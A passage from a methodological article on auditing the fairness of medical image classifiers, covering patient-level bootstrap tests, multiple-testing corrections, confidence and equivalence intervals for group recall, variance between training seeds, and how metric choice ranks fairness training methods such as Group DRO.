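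The bias doesn't necessarily disappear when an evaluator compares two models on the same patients. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) give an example in which the old model has a rate of 0.50 in both groups and the updated model has rates of 0.50 and 0.55, so the true gap widens by 5 percentage points. With 2,000 patients in the first group and 500 in the second, the audit overestimates the old model's gap by about 2 points on average but measures the new model's gap almost correctly, so it shows an increase of only about 3 points. Repeating the audit over ten periods and averaging the results reduces the scatter but still gives an increase of about 3 points, which makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

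### A test that resamples patients

The double correction works for the variance, but most audits report the best-worst gap. Lotfinia and colleagues tested that gap directly, using a bootstrap that keeps only the variation due to chance. Their procedure for one model and one attribute, such as race, is as follows.

1. Compute the measure in each group on the full test set, and take the highest value minus the lowest. This is the observed gap.
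2. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, with replacement. Each drawn patient brings along all of their images.
3. Recompute the measure in each group, and subtract that group's value on the full test set. What remains is the group's chance movement. Take the highest movement minus the lowest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times. The average of the results is the chance gap.
5. Compute the p value, which is essentially the share of the 1,000 results that are at least as large as the observed gap. (They add 1 to both counts so that it can't be zero.)
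6. Correct the p values for the number of models tested.

The method works because the recentring in step 3 removes the real differences between the groups. If one resample gives model 1 recalls of 0.91, 0.80 and 0.82, subtracting the original 0.90, 0.84 and 0.76 leaves changes of +0.01, −0.04 and +0.06, so this resample contributes a gap of 0.10.

One of their pneumothorax models shows how far an ordinary bootstrap can mislead. With all hospitals pooled, its race gap in AUROC was 0.041. The recentred test gave a corrected p value of 0.54, so the gap is consistent with chance. But the ordinary bootstrap interval ran from 0.017 to 0.112, and an evaluator might call the gap real because that interval excludes zero.

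Resampling patients instead of images matters because images of the same person resemble each other. The MIMIC-CXR test set had 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, about four each. If an old scar sets off a false alarm on one of a patient's images, it will probably do so on the next. To measure the effect, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among patients 100 times, keeping each patient's images together. After shuffling, any difference between the "race groups" is chance, so a sound test should give a p value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. They compared their procedure with one that treats every image as independent:

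| Share of tests with p below 0.05 after shuffling | Resampling patients | Counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Recall | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| FPR | 5.2% | 52.0% |

If there were no race difference in FPR, an evaluator who counted images instead of patients would still find a "significant" one about half the time. The chance gap in FPR was typically 2.1 times as large when counting patients as when counting images, which is equivalent to having less than a quarter as many independent images. The effect on recall is smaller, probably because few patients have many images that show the same finding.

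The team also checked how often the test detects real differences. They added random noise to the scores of the smallest shuffled group, enough to produce a typical AUROC gap of 0.042, and the test detected the difference in only 25% of cases. With more noise and a typical gap of 0.078, it did so in 64% of cases. In data of this size, a non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the classifier performs equally well across groups.

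Readers can apply a rougher version of the test to published results if the paper gives each group's value and size. They simulate groups of those sizes that all share the overall value and check how often the simulated gap is at least as large as the published one. Lotfinia and colleagues did this for nine studies from six kinds of medical imaging. At most 1 of 34 AUROC differences was significant, compared with 36 of 49 differences in recall or FPR. The published papers didn't include patient identifiers, so this version has to count images rather than patients. The team widened the chance gap to allow for that, and 16 of the 21 differences from chest X-ray studies remained significant.

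### Many groups, many tests

An evaluator who runs 117 tests on equal groups at the 5% level should expect about six false findings. False findings also arise when someone scans a table of ten groups and tests only the worst. If all ten are equal, there is a 40% chance that at least one group's estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from the true value.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The Holm–Bonferroni version sorts the p values and relaxes the limit a little after each significant one. Both keep the chance of even one false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Lotfinia and colleagues used, instead limits the expected share of false findings among all significant ones. With four p values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, Bonferroni and Holm–Bonferroni accept only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg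 accepts the first three. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a survey of many models, but the stricter corrections are safer for a claim that one particular group is at risk.

The correction also affects how many resamples the evaluator needs. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible p value is about 0.001. The Bonferroni limit for 117 tests is 0.0004, so no gap could count as significant, however large.

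Running fewer tests helps too. Comparing every pair of the 180 combinations of sex, age, race and insurance in the 2020 audit would take 16,110 tests. Sutariya and Petersen's meval toolbox compares each subgroup with a single complementary group, which would take 180 tests. The complement reverses every attribute, so women under 25 are compared with men aged 25 and over. A significant difference could then come from age alone or sex alone. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* compares each subgroup with all remaining cases, which is easier to interpret.

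To test a difference between groups, Sutariya and Petersen shuffle the group labels many times and compare the observed difference with those from the shuffled labels. They first divide each difference by its standard error, so that groups of unequal size or variability don't distort the comparison. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results, because no correction can account for comparisons the evaluator made by eye.

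### Intervals for a single group

A test of the gap doesn't measure the uncertainty in each group's recall. The evaluator needs a confidence interval for that. The textbook formula, recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is a poor choice because if a model detects all 10 ill patients in a group, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1.

The Wilson interval avoids this. With measured recall *p*, *n* ill patients and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

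(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 10 runs from 0.72 to 1. For model 1, the interval is 0.88 to 0.92 in group A, 0.78 to 0.88 in group B and 0.63 to 0.86 in group C.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how often such intervals contain the true value. They used 19 models on 12 classification tasks, estimated the distribution of each model's outputs, and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. With only 10 cases, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time, against 91% for the ordinary percentile bootstrap. The advantage mattered only below about 25 cases. The textbook formula performed poorly, and the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. They recommend the percentile bootstrap as the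 most reliable all-round method. This recommendation doesn't contradict Lum and colleagues, because a single group's accuracy doesn't have the upward bias of a summary over groups.

The type of bootstrap also matters. A "basic" bootstrap interval has the same width as the percentile interval but flips it around the estimate, and André and colleagues found it the least reliable in most settings. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether an update had changed a recall gap by more than half a percentage point, and the worse method gave more firm conclusions. Switching from percentile to basic intervals raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. In 13 of those 43, the wrong conclusion was that the gap had shrunk.

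DeLong's method is the standard way to estimate the uncertainty of an AUROC. For each ill patient, it calculates the share of healthy patients with a lower score, and for each healthy patient, the share of ill patients with a higher score. The variance of the AUROC is the variance of the first set of shares divided by the number of ill patients, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of healthy patients. The seven patients in the first section had an AUROC of 0.83. The shares are 1, 0.75 and 0.75 for the three ill patients and 0.33, 1, 1 and 1 for the four healthy ones, which gives a standard error of 0.19. The 95% interval would run from 0.47 to 1.20, but an AUROC can't exceed 1. Sutariya and Petersen use Newcombe's method instead for groups of 50 or fewer and for groups that the model separates perfectly.

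André and colleagues estimate that classification studies need about 250 cases to get a confidence interval with a total width of 0.1. Recall is calculated only on ill patients, so at a prevalence of 10%, a group would need about 2,500 patients to estimate its recall to within 5 percentage points either way.

Published intervals show the same pattern. In the cardiomegaly test of *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, recall was 0.43 ± 0.02 for White patients (12,635 images) and 0.60 ± 0.06 for Black patients (1,164 images). One subgroup that the algorithm discovered had a recall of 0.39 ± 0.18. These are Wilson intervals, which assume independent cases, but many patients in the Stanford collection have several images, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping one image per patient, as Sutariya and Petersen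 did, or by resampling patients.

### Showing that groups perform alike

Watson and colleagues object that many fairness assessments call a model fair merely because a test found no significant difference. They propose equivalence testing, which drug researchers use to show that two treatments work equally well. The evaluator starts by assuming that the groups differ too much and has to find evidence against that assumption.

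The evaluator first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would still be acceptable. The examples here use the range already mentioned, a ratio of recalls between 0.80 and 1.25. The evaluator then computes a 90% confidence interval for the ratio and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a ratio of 0.80 or less and one against a ratio of 1.25 or more. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, matching the level of each test.

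Here is the rule applied to groups C and A in the running example:

| | Recall in C divided by recall in A | 90% interval | Inside 0.80 to 1.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.96 | No |
| Model 2 | 0.95 | 0.82 to 1.09 | Yes |
| Model 3 | 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.94 | No |

Only model 2 passes, and it has the lowest recall in every group, so an evaluator who uses equivalence testing still has to check for levelling down.

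The evaluator can also calculate beforehand how many patients the test needs. Watson and colleagues aimed for 80% power, meaning that a model with truly equal recall passes four times out of five. They assumed a recall of 0.75 and a prevalence of 25%. The last column follows from their figures.

| Disadvantaged group's share of patients | Patients needed | Ill patients in the disadvantaged group |
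|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,600 | 65 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 75 |
| 50% | 900 | 113 |

The number of patients needed depends heavily on prevalence, because recall is calculated only from patients who have the disease. With a quarter of patients in the disadvantaged group, the total rises from 1,200 to 3,100 at a prevalence of 10% and to 30,700 at 1%. In one lung cancer study, 6% of 1,465 patients had Asian ancestry and a quarter had the gene mutation the model was meant to detect. About 22 Asian patients therefore had the mutation, which is too few to show equal recall, although the same data could show equal specificity.

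An evaluator who tests the FNR instead of recall, with the same ratio margin, needs about 11,100 patients instead of 1,200. If the privileged group has a recall of 0.75, the margin allows the other group a recall from 0.60 to 0.94, but an FNR only from 0.20 to 0.31.

The margin of 0.80 is hard to defend in medicine. Watson and colleagues point out that a model could meet it while detecting 95 of 100 cancers in one group and only 76 of 100 in another. They suggest basing the margin on numbers that a clinician can judge. If at most 5 extra missed cancers per 100 are acceptable, the ratio must be at least 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. With the other assumptions unchanged, this margin raises the required sample from 1,200 patients to about 23,000, or to about 3,700 if the model's recall is 0.95 instead of 0.75. Few public test sets have that many independent patients, so most audits can't show equality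 to a clinically sensible margin. Watson and colleagues also cover only two groups at a time and leave the extension to several groups to future work.

### Groups too small to test

Many evaluators leave out noisy groups. Lotfinia and colleagues required at least 20 labelled images per group, including at least one with the finding and one without. This minimum is low for measuring recall, since a group of 20 images might include only one with the finding, and its recall could then only be 0 or 1. Meval lets the user choose the minimum.

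A higher minimum makes the summaries more stable, but it removes the patients the audit was meant to protect. If the evaluator of model 1 dropped group C for having only 50 ill patients, worst-group recall would rise from 0.76 to 0.84 and the gap would fall from 0.14 to 0.06. Lum and colleagues object to this practice because it may further marginalize already marginalized people. In the census data they used, some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 members, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had just one.

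The evaluator can report how large a difference the data could have revealed, instead of excluding a group. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit procedure tested on synthetic patients, compares each gap with its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test would probably find. For recall, this depends mostly on the number of ill patients in the smaller group. With 1,000 ill patients in A, 50 in C and an overall recall of 0.885, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.13. To detect a difference of 0.05, C would need roughly 470 ill patients.

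A test can't detect a significant disadvantage in a group below a certain size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, call this the "no-power" zone. If a model gives negative decisions to 90% of the population, negative decisions for every member of a group are significant only if the group has at least 35 members. The same calculation applies to missed diagnoses. The network that Pham and colleagues trained missed 86% of rare findings in MIMIC-CXR, so a group would need about 25 such findings, all missed, for a test to show that the network did worse on that group than on the rest.

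Ferrara and colleagues keep small groups in the analysis but switch from a standard test to a Bayesian one when any of the counts falls below 30. The Bayesian test starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates that assumption with the observed counts, and gives a range for the difference between the group and everyone else. The ranges are usable even for tiny groups, but they are very wide because the data contain little information. With very few patients, the starting assumption also influences the result.

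*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures how quickly detection improves with subgroup size. In its simulations, one subgroup had a built-in disadvantage of 0.15. A test detected it in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a significant result as unresolved rather than fair, and publishing its count and interval alongside the summary. The evaluator can then collect more data or merge the group with a similar one. If someone suspects harm in a group too small for any test, the paper suggests examining how the model reaches its decisions and which features it uses.

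## Separating the model from its training run: seed variance

The tests in the previous section treat the model as fixed and estimate how its results would change with other patients. But training also involves chance, so retraining the same network with a different random seed can change the group results. This matters for claims about a training method, because one run may happen to produce an unusually small or large best-worst gap.

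### What a seed changes

Besides the order of the training images, the seed usually determines the network's initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the small random changes made to the images, such as rotations (augmentation). In some studies the seed also determines which patients go into the training and test sets.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues separated two of these sources, initial weights and data order, in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023). They trained small networks on US census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and compared the errors for men and women. Their fairness measure, average odds, is the mean of the sex differences in recall and false positive rate. They trained 50 networks that differed only in initial weights and 50 that differed only in data order. Average odds was similar across the networks with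 different initial weights. Across those with different data orders, it varied about as much as it did across networks that differed in both.

They also tracked average odds from epoch 100 to epoch 300, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The average correlation was 0.94 between runs that shared a data order and 0.04 between runs that shared initial weights. Average odds also jumped from one epoch to the next within a single run, because it depended mostly on the most recent training batches.

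Ganesh and colleagues found that the values from 200 epochs of one run had almost the same distribution as the final values of 200 separate runs, so a developer could estimate seed variance from the saved versions of a single network. This method may not suit chest X-ray models, because developers often stop training them early. In the 2021 underdiagnosis audit, training ended after 10 epochs without improvement, which leaves few epochs to compare. Because the values vary between epochs, a developer could also save the network at whichever epoch happened to show a small gap.

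Data order is not always the main source of variance. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of four networks on five kinds of medical images. The copies differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer, yet accuracy on breast ultrasound images differed by up to 16% between copies of one network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) offers a likely reason. Jordan reproduced an earlier finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights can produce as much disagreement between runs as changing everything, although this depended on how long training lasted.

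An evaluator should therefore vary all the sources of variation together, including the choice of data and training settings. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) recommend this for comparisons of training methods in general in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Fixing the seed does not make runs identical. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* reports differences of up to 12.6% in fairness measures between runs with the same data, software, hardware and seed. These differences came from the deep learning software itself.

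### Why groups vary more than the average

Average performance can stay almost constant while a group's result changes a lot. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) studied language models that detect toxic comments. When only the seed changed, one model's balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its equalized-odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

Ganesh then examined training settings as well as seeds in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). "Model multiplicity" means that many models reach similar accuracy but behave differently. He trained 65 models to classify perceived gender in photographs of faces, varying the seed, learning rate, batch size, augmentation, optimizer and architecture. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy for older Asian people ranged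 from 88.46% to 98.08%. For Asian people of all ages, accuracy depended more on the seed than on any training setting.

The group of older Asian people was probably tiny, so its wide range is less alarming than it looks. The two percentages match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52, so the worst and best models may differ by only five photographs.

Scores for small test groups vary more because retraining changes the model's decision on some borderline patients, and these changes mostly cancel out in a large group. Lockfisch and colleagues found that at least two of the 50 copies disagreed on 1.2% to 50% of test images, depending on the data and the network, but nearly all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best one. On chest X-rays, one network's accuracy averaged 83.0% over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

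If the changes are independent from patient to patient, their effect follows a simple formula. Write *p*ᵢ for the share of training runs that detect patient *i*. The variance of recall between runs, in a test group of *n* ill patients, is then

(1/*n*²) Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

Suppose 20% of the ill patients in every group are borderline and each is detected in half of the runs, while all runs agree on the rest. The standard deviation of recall between runs is then 0.007 in group A of the running example, which has 1,000 ill patients, and 0.032 in group C, which has 50.

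The other possible cause is that the network trains on few examples of a small group, so the random choices may have more effect on what it learns about that group. Ganesh and colleagues found evidence for this in the census data. Women with high incomes were the rarest combination of sex and income in the training data, and the share of them whose prediction changed between epochs was almost twice that of any other combination. A small test group makes the estimate of such a share less precise but does not by itself make the share larger.

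The medical evidence suggests that differences between patient groups vary across seeds mostly because some test groups are small. Amir, van de Meent and Wallace (2021), in *On the Impact of Random Seeds on the Fairness of Clinical Classifiers*, trained models to predict hospital deaths and 25 conditions from the notes of intensive care patients. They used 1,000 pairs of seeds, one seed for the initial weights and one for the data order. Among models whose validation AUROC was within 0.01 of the best, differences between demographic groups varied widely, especially for small groups. The test set for predicting deaths had 1,860 White patients and only 49 Asian patients. When the team cut every group to the size of the smallest, results for the large groups became about as variable as those for the small ones.

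They also tried to pick seeds that gave both high performance and small group differences. This brought no significant improvement because, for most conditions, a seed's group differences on the validation patients predicted its differences on the test patients weakly or not at all.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a way to test whether accuracy on a group varies between training runs more than the group's size explains. The researchers trained ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in the random weights of their final training stage, and measured how much the classifiers' accuracy varied for each skin type. They then shuffled the skin types among the test images to see how much variation to expect from group size alone.

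| Fitzpatrick skin type | Test images | p value for extra variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV varied more than expected, and its p value of 0.03 would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. The researchers call the result exploratory.

If most of the variation between seeds comes from borderline cases in a small test set, a seed that does well on that set should not keep its advantage on new cases. Jordan tested this with 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. He split the test images in half, and the quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. He estimated that the variance in the networks' true accuracy was about one-twentieth of the variance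 in their test-set accuracy.

Real differences between runs did appear when he stopped training too early or tested on images unlike the training images. The second exception matters for patient groups that are rare in the training data. The underspecification study also retrained a model for diabetic eye disease ten times. Its AUROC varied more between runs on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test images, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

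An evaluator can repeat Jordan's check on patients by splitting each group's test set in half and calculating the gap between groups for every run on each half. If the runs with large gaps on one half also have large gaps on the other, the runs really differ in how they treat the groups. If not, the differences between runs are mostly chance.

### The order of averaging

With several runs, an evaluator has to decide whether to average the group results first and then calculate the summary, or the reverse. Here is an invented example with five seeds:

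| Seed | Recall in A | Recall in B | Gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Mean | 0.784 | 0.780 | 0.044 | 0.760 |

The mean of the five gaps is 0.044, eleven times the gap of 0.004 between the mean recalls. The mean of the five minima is 0.760, which is 0.020 below the lower of the two mean recalls, 0.780.

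The gap of the means shows whether the training method consistently favors one group. This method doesn't, since A does better with three seeds and B with two. If a hospital trains the network once and tests it on these patients, it should expect to measure a gap of 0.044, the mean of the gaps, though nobody can say beforehand which group will do worse.

The same distinction applies to the minimum. A developer reporting the method's average recall for its worst-served group should give 0.780. A hospital that will use one network should plan for a worst-group recall of about 0.760.

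The mean of the gaps is always at least as large as the gap of the means, because differences in opposite directions cancel only if the evaluator averages first. Similarly, the mean of the minima is never higher than the minimum of the means. A paper that averages first will therefore usually look better on both summaries than one that averages last, even if the networks are identical.

The mean of the gaps, 0.044, also includes chance variation from the test set. Part of it may come from borderline patients whose results change from run to run, and these differences would not recur on new patients. The mean is therefore the gap to expect in a test of this size, and the true gap of a typical network may be smaller.

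### More seeds cannot replace patients

When an evaluator tests *S* networks on the same patients and averages their recall, the variance of that average is approximately

σ²(test) + σ²(seed)/*S*.

Here σ²(seed) is the variance between runs on one test set. σ²(test) is the variance that would remain with an unlimited number of runs, because the test set is only a sample of patients. Training more networks reduces only the contribution from σ²(seed).

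Suppose a group has 100 ill patients. Every run detects 70 of them, and 10 are never detected. Each of the remaining 20 is detected in half of the runs, independently of the others. The average recall is 0.80, and the seed variance is 20 × 0.25 / 100², or 0.0005. The variance of the *p*ᵢ between patients is 0.11, which gives a test-sampling variance of 0.11/100, or 0.0011.

| Number of runs | Standard error, 100 ill patients | Standard error, 400 ill patients |
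|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| Unlimited | 0.033 | 0.017 |

Going from one training run to five reduces the error a little, and further runs barely reduce it. Testing four times as many patients halves the error.

For a single run, the two variances add up to 0.0016, so the standard error is 0.04. The ordinary formula √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*) from the previous section gives the same number. That formula already allows for borderline patients, so an evaluator who adds the seed variance measured on the test set counts their effect twice.

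In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected standard deviations between seeds from medical imaging studies. The values ranged from 0.002 to 0.024, and they added a typical value of 0.01 to the usual test-sampling error. In their simulations, a claim that one method beats another by about 1 percentage point was then likely to be false, however many cases the test set contained. But 0.01 is probably somewhat too high for large test sets. The standard deviations came from test sets of only 16 to 188 cases, so much of that variation could come from borderline cases whose changes would cancel out in a larger test set. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate the problem for this reason. They expect the effect on subgroups to be worse, but did not test this.

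Their argument does hold for real differences between runs. If one network is truly better than another trained in the same way, testing more patients only measures that difference more precisely. An evaluator who wants to compare training methods needs more training runs.

### What a published "±" covers

Papers use "±" for at least three quantities. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much runs differ. The standard error is the SD divided by √*S*, and measures the uncertainty of the average over *S* runs. A 95% interval for the average extends further than the standard error, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. Its half-width is 1.24 SDs for five runs and 2.48 for three, if the results are roughly normally distributed.

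The five recalls in group A above have a mean of 0.784. A paper could report this as 0.784 ± 0.029 (SD), ± 0.013 (standard error) or ± 0.036 (95% interval). None of the three includes the variation that comes from which patients happened to be in the test set. The SD is also uncertain. With five runs, the true SD could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, and with three runs, from 0.5 to 6.3 times.

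For their 2021 underdiagnosis audit, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each network five times, keeping the same training, validation and test patients. Their 95% intervals therefore describe variation between the five trained networks. For MIMIC-CXR they reported an average AUROC of 0.834 ± 0.001, so the five networks performed almost identically on those test patients. The result for a new sample of patients from the same hospital could still differ by more than 0.001.

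The difference is greatest for small groups. The NIH test set probably contained about 27 images with a finding from patients over 80. At an underdiagnosis rate of 0.30, the test-sampling standard error for 27 independent cases is 0.09. If five networks classified these images identically, the interval across runs would have zero width, but the rate for other patients over 80 would be just as uncertain.

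Pham and colleagues retrained their networks with three seeds on VinDr-CXR but not on MIMIC-CXR. With the lowest precision floor, they reported an FNR of 0.249 ± 0.051 on rare findings but did not define the "±". The 95% interval for the average is 0.12 to 0.38 if the "±" is an SD, 0.03 to 0.47 if it is a standard error, and 0.20 to 0.30 if it is already a 95% half-width.

Their main table gives a different interval, calculated by bootstrapping the test images for a single network. That network's FNR was 0.269, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.40. For the worst age group, the three runs gave 0.089 ± 0.038, while the single network's bootstrap interval ran from 0.00 to 0.50. The three runs therefore make the result look far more certain than the few test cases allow. They do support the narrower claim that the new thresholds reduced missed findings on these test images with more than one seed.

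In *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (2026), Shu, Chen and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two types of heart failure. They trained it with five seeds, which controlled the initial weights and the data order, and reported results aggregated over the runs. They calculated their 95% intervals by resampling the test set 1,000 times, so the intervals, as described, reflect the choice of test patients but not the variation between training runs.

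The image-only network had an AUROC of 0.736 for 50 Black patients (interval 0.598 to 0.870) and 0.612 for 243 White patients (0.538 to 0.683). If the two estimates are independent, the interval for the difference of 0.124 is about −0.03 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with no difference.

Another of their intervals seems too wide to come from resampling the test images alone. Specificity for all patients was 0.532, with an interval from 0.364 to 0.774. Roughly 140 or more of the 347 test images should count towards specificity, and resampling that many at a fixed threshold should give an interval of about 0.45 to 0.61. The published interval may also include some other variation, perhaps between runs.

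In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, Yata, Jena and colleagues (2026) used five seeds, each of which changed both the training run and the split of the same 768 people into training and test sets. The average recall gap between three age groups was 0.328 for a standard model and 0.303 for a network trained to ignore age, with SDs above 0.27. These SDs reflect variation from both training and the choice of patients. They are so large because the oldest group was tiny. In the main test set, only 9 people over 50 had diabetes, so detecting one more raised that group's recall by 11 percentage points. The five test sets also overlap, so dividing the SD by √5 would make the average look more certain than it is.

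Reporting only the best run causes a different problem, because readers can't tell how far it exceeds typical performance. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a detector for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Its main table gives an AUROC of 0.961, the highest of five seeds. The average was 0.934, with an SD of 0.019. The paper discloses this and uses the average as its estimate of expected performance.

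| Study | Training runs | Published uncertainty | Includes variation between runs | Includes choice of test patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues | 5 | 95% interval | Yes | No |
| Pham and colleagues, main results | 1 | 95% bootstrap interval | No | Yes |
| Pham and colleagues, repeated runs | 3 | Undefined "±" | Yes | No |
| Shu and colleagues | 5 | 95% bootstrap interval | Not by the description | Yes |
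| Yata and colleagues | 5 | SD, new split each time | Yes | Yes, with overlapping test sets |

### Resampling runs and patients together

An evaluator comparing two groups should keep the results paired by seed. In the five-seed example, the seeds that raised recall in A lowered it in B. The differences A − B are 0.04, −0.04, 0.07, −0.06 and 0.01, with an SD of 0.054. Treating the two groups' results as independent would give an SD of 0.038 and underestimate the uncertainty of the gap. With the paired SD, the 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.063 to 0.071, and it would be wider if it included the uncertainty from the choice of test patients.

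Pairing also helps when two training methods use the same seeds, particularly if the seed changes the test set. Yata and colleagues found that the recall gap fell with three of the five seeds, rose with one and stayed the same with one. Each comparison used the same patients for both methods, so these five changes are more informative than two averages with large standard deviations.

To cover runs and patients in one interval, the evaluator can extend the bootstrap over patients:

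1. From the *S* trained networks, draw *S* with replacement.
2. Resample the test patients as in the previous section, keeping each patient's images together.
3. Calculate each group's result for every drawn network on the same drawn patients.
4. Average and summarize in the order that fits the question, for example the gap of the means.
5. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

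When two methods are compared, step 1 should draw their networks in pairs that share a training seed. A best-worst gap still has the upward bias described in the previous section, so this interval is safer for each group's recall or for the signed difference between two named groups.

The combined bootstrap has two weaknesses that partly offset each other. With few networks, it underestimates the SD between runs, by about 11% for five runs and 18% for three. It also counts the borderline patients more than once, because their results vary both when the evaluator resamples networks and when they resample patients. In the example with 100 ill patients and five runs, the standard error is about 0.037 instead of 0.035.

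If Jordan's half-and-half check shows no real differences between runs, the evaluator can skip step 1 and resample only the patients, using each patient's average result over all the networks. In the same example, this gives the correct 0.035. This shortcut would be too optimistic if some runs really did perform worse on a group, and five runs are too few to rule that out.

Both versions describe the average result of several networks, but a hospital usually installs one. A developer can instead reduce the variation between runs by combining the networks into an ensemble, which averages their scores for each patient. In the figures that Sanchez and colleagues collected, the SD of AUROC for detecting cancer in lymph nodes fell from 0.024 for single networks to 0.005 for ensembles. But an ensemble has its own scores and its own best threshold, so the evaluator has to measure its group results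 directly.

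## Comparing training methods: when the metric picks the winner

Many papers claim that a new way of training makes a medical classifier fairer. To test such a claim, the evaluator trains networks with the old and new methods and compares their results across patient groups. The choice of metric affects this comparison, and developers also use the metric to decide which of their many trained networks to keep.

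### Ordinary training, balancing and Group DRO

Ordinary training, which most papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), lowers the average loss over all training images. Every image counts equally, so larger groups have more influence. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained on 45,102 real images of White patients and 2,452 of Asian patients from MIMIC-CXR. With ordinary training, the White patients have about 18 times as much influence as the Asian patients.

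Group balancing draws the training images so that every group appears equally often. In this example, each image of an Asian patient would appear in training about 18 times as often as each image of a White patient. Balancing adds no new patients, so the network may memorize the repeated images. Balancing also leaves the prevalence within each group unchanged, so the network can still learn that young patients are usually healthy.

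Group DRO gives each group a weight. After every batch of images, it multiplies each weight by exp(*η* × the group's loss), where the developer chooses *η*, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start at 0.5 each, their losses are 0.3 and 0.6, and *η* is 1, the new weights are 0.43 and 0.57. Training concentrates more and more on the group with the higher loss until that loss falls. But a high loss does not always mean that the network serves a group badly. If a network simply predicts each group's prevalence for every patient in it, its loss is 0.69 in a group where half the patients are ill and 0.20 in a group where 5% are. Group DRO would concentrate on the group with more disease, although the network can't tell ill from healthy patients in either group.

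### Eleven methods, two rankings

For MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models to compare ordinary training with ten other methods. They used ten medical image data sets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. For each method, data set and patient attribute, they tried 20 combinations of training settings and reported averages over three random seeds.

The study measured AUROC, the worst group's AUROC and the gap between the best and worst groups. It ranked eleven methods on each of 18 combinations of data set and attribute, then averaged each method's ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain, and a Nemenyi test then compares pairs of methods. With eleven methods and 18 combinations, two average ranks must differ by roughly 3.5 for the difference to be significant.

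| Method | Average rank on worst-group AUROC | Average rank on AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 2.79 (1st) | 6.41 (9th) |
| Ordinary training | 5.12 (4th) | 5.64 (joint 4th) |
| Group DRO | 5.69 (5th) | 5.20 (1st) |
| Group balancing | 6.13 (6th) | 7.49 (11th) |
| EnD | 8.19 (11th) | 5.35 (2nd) |

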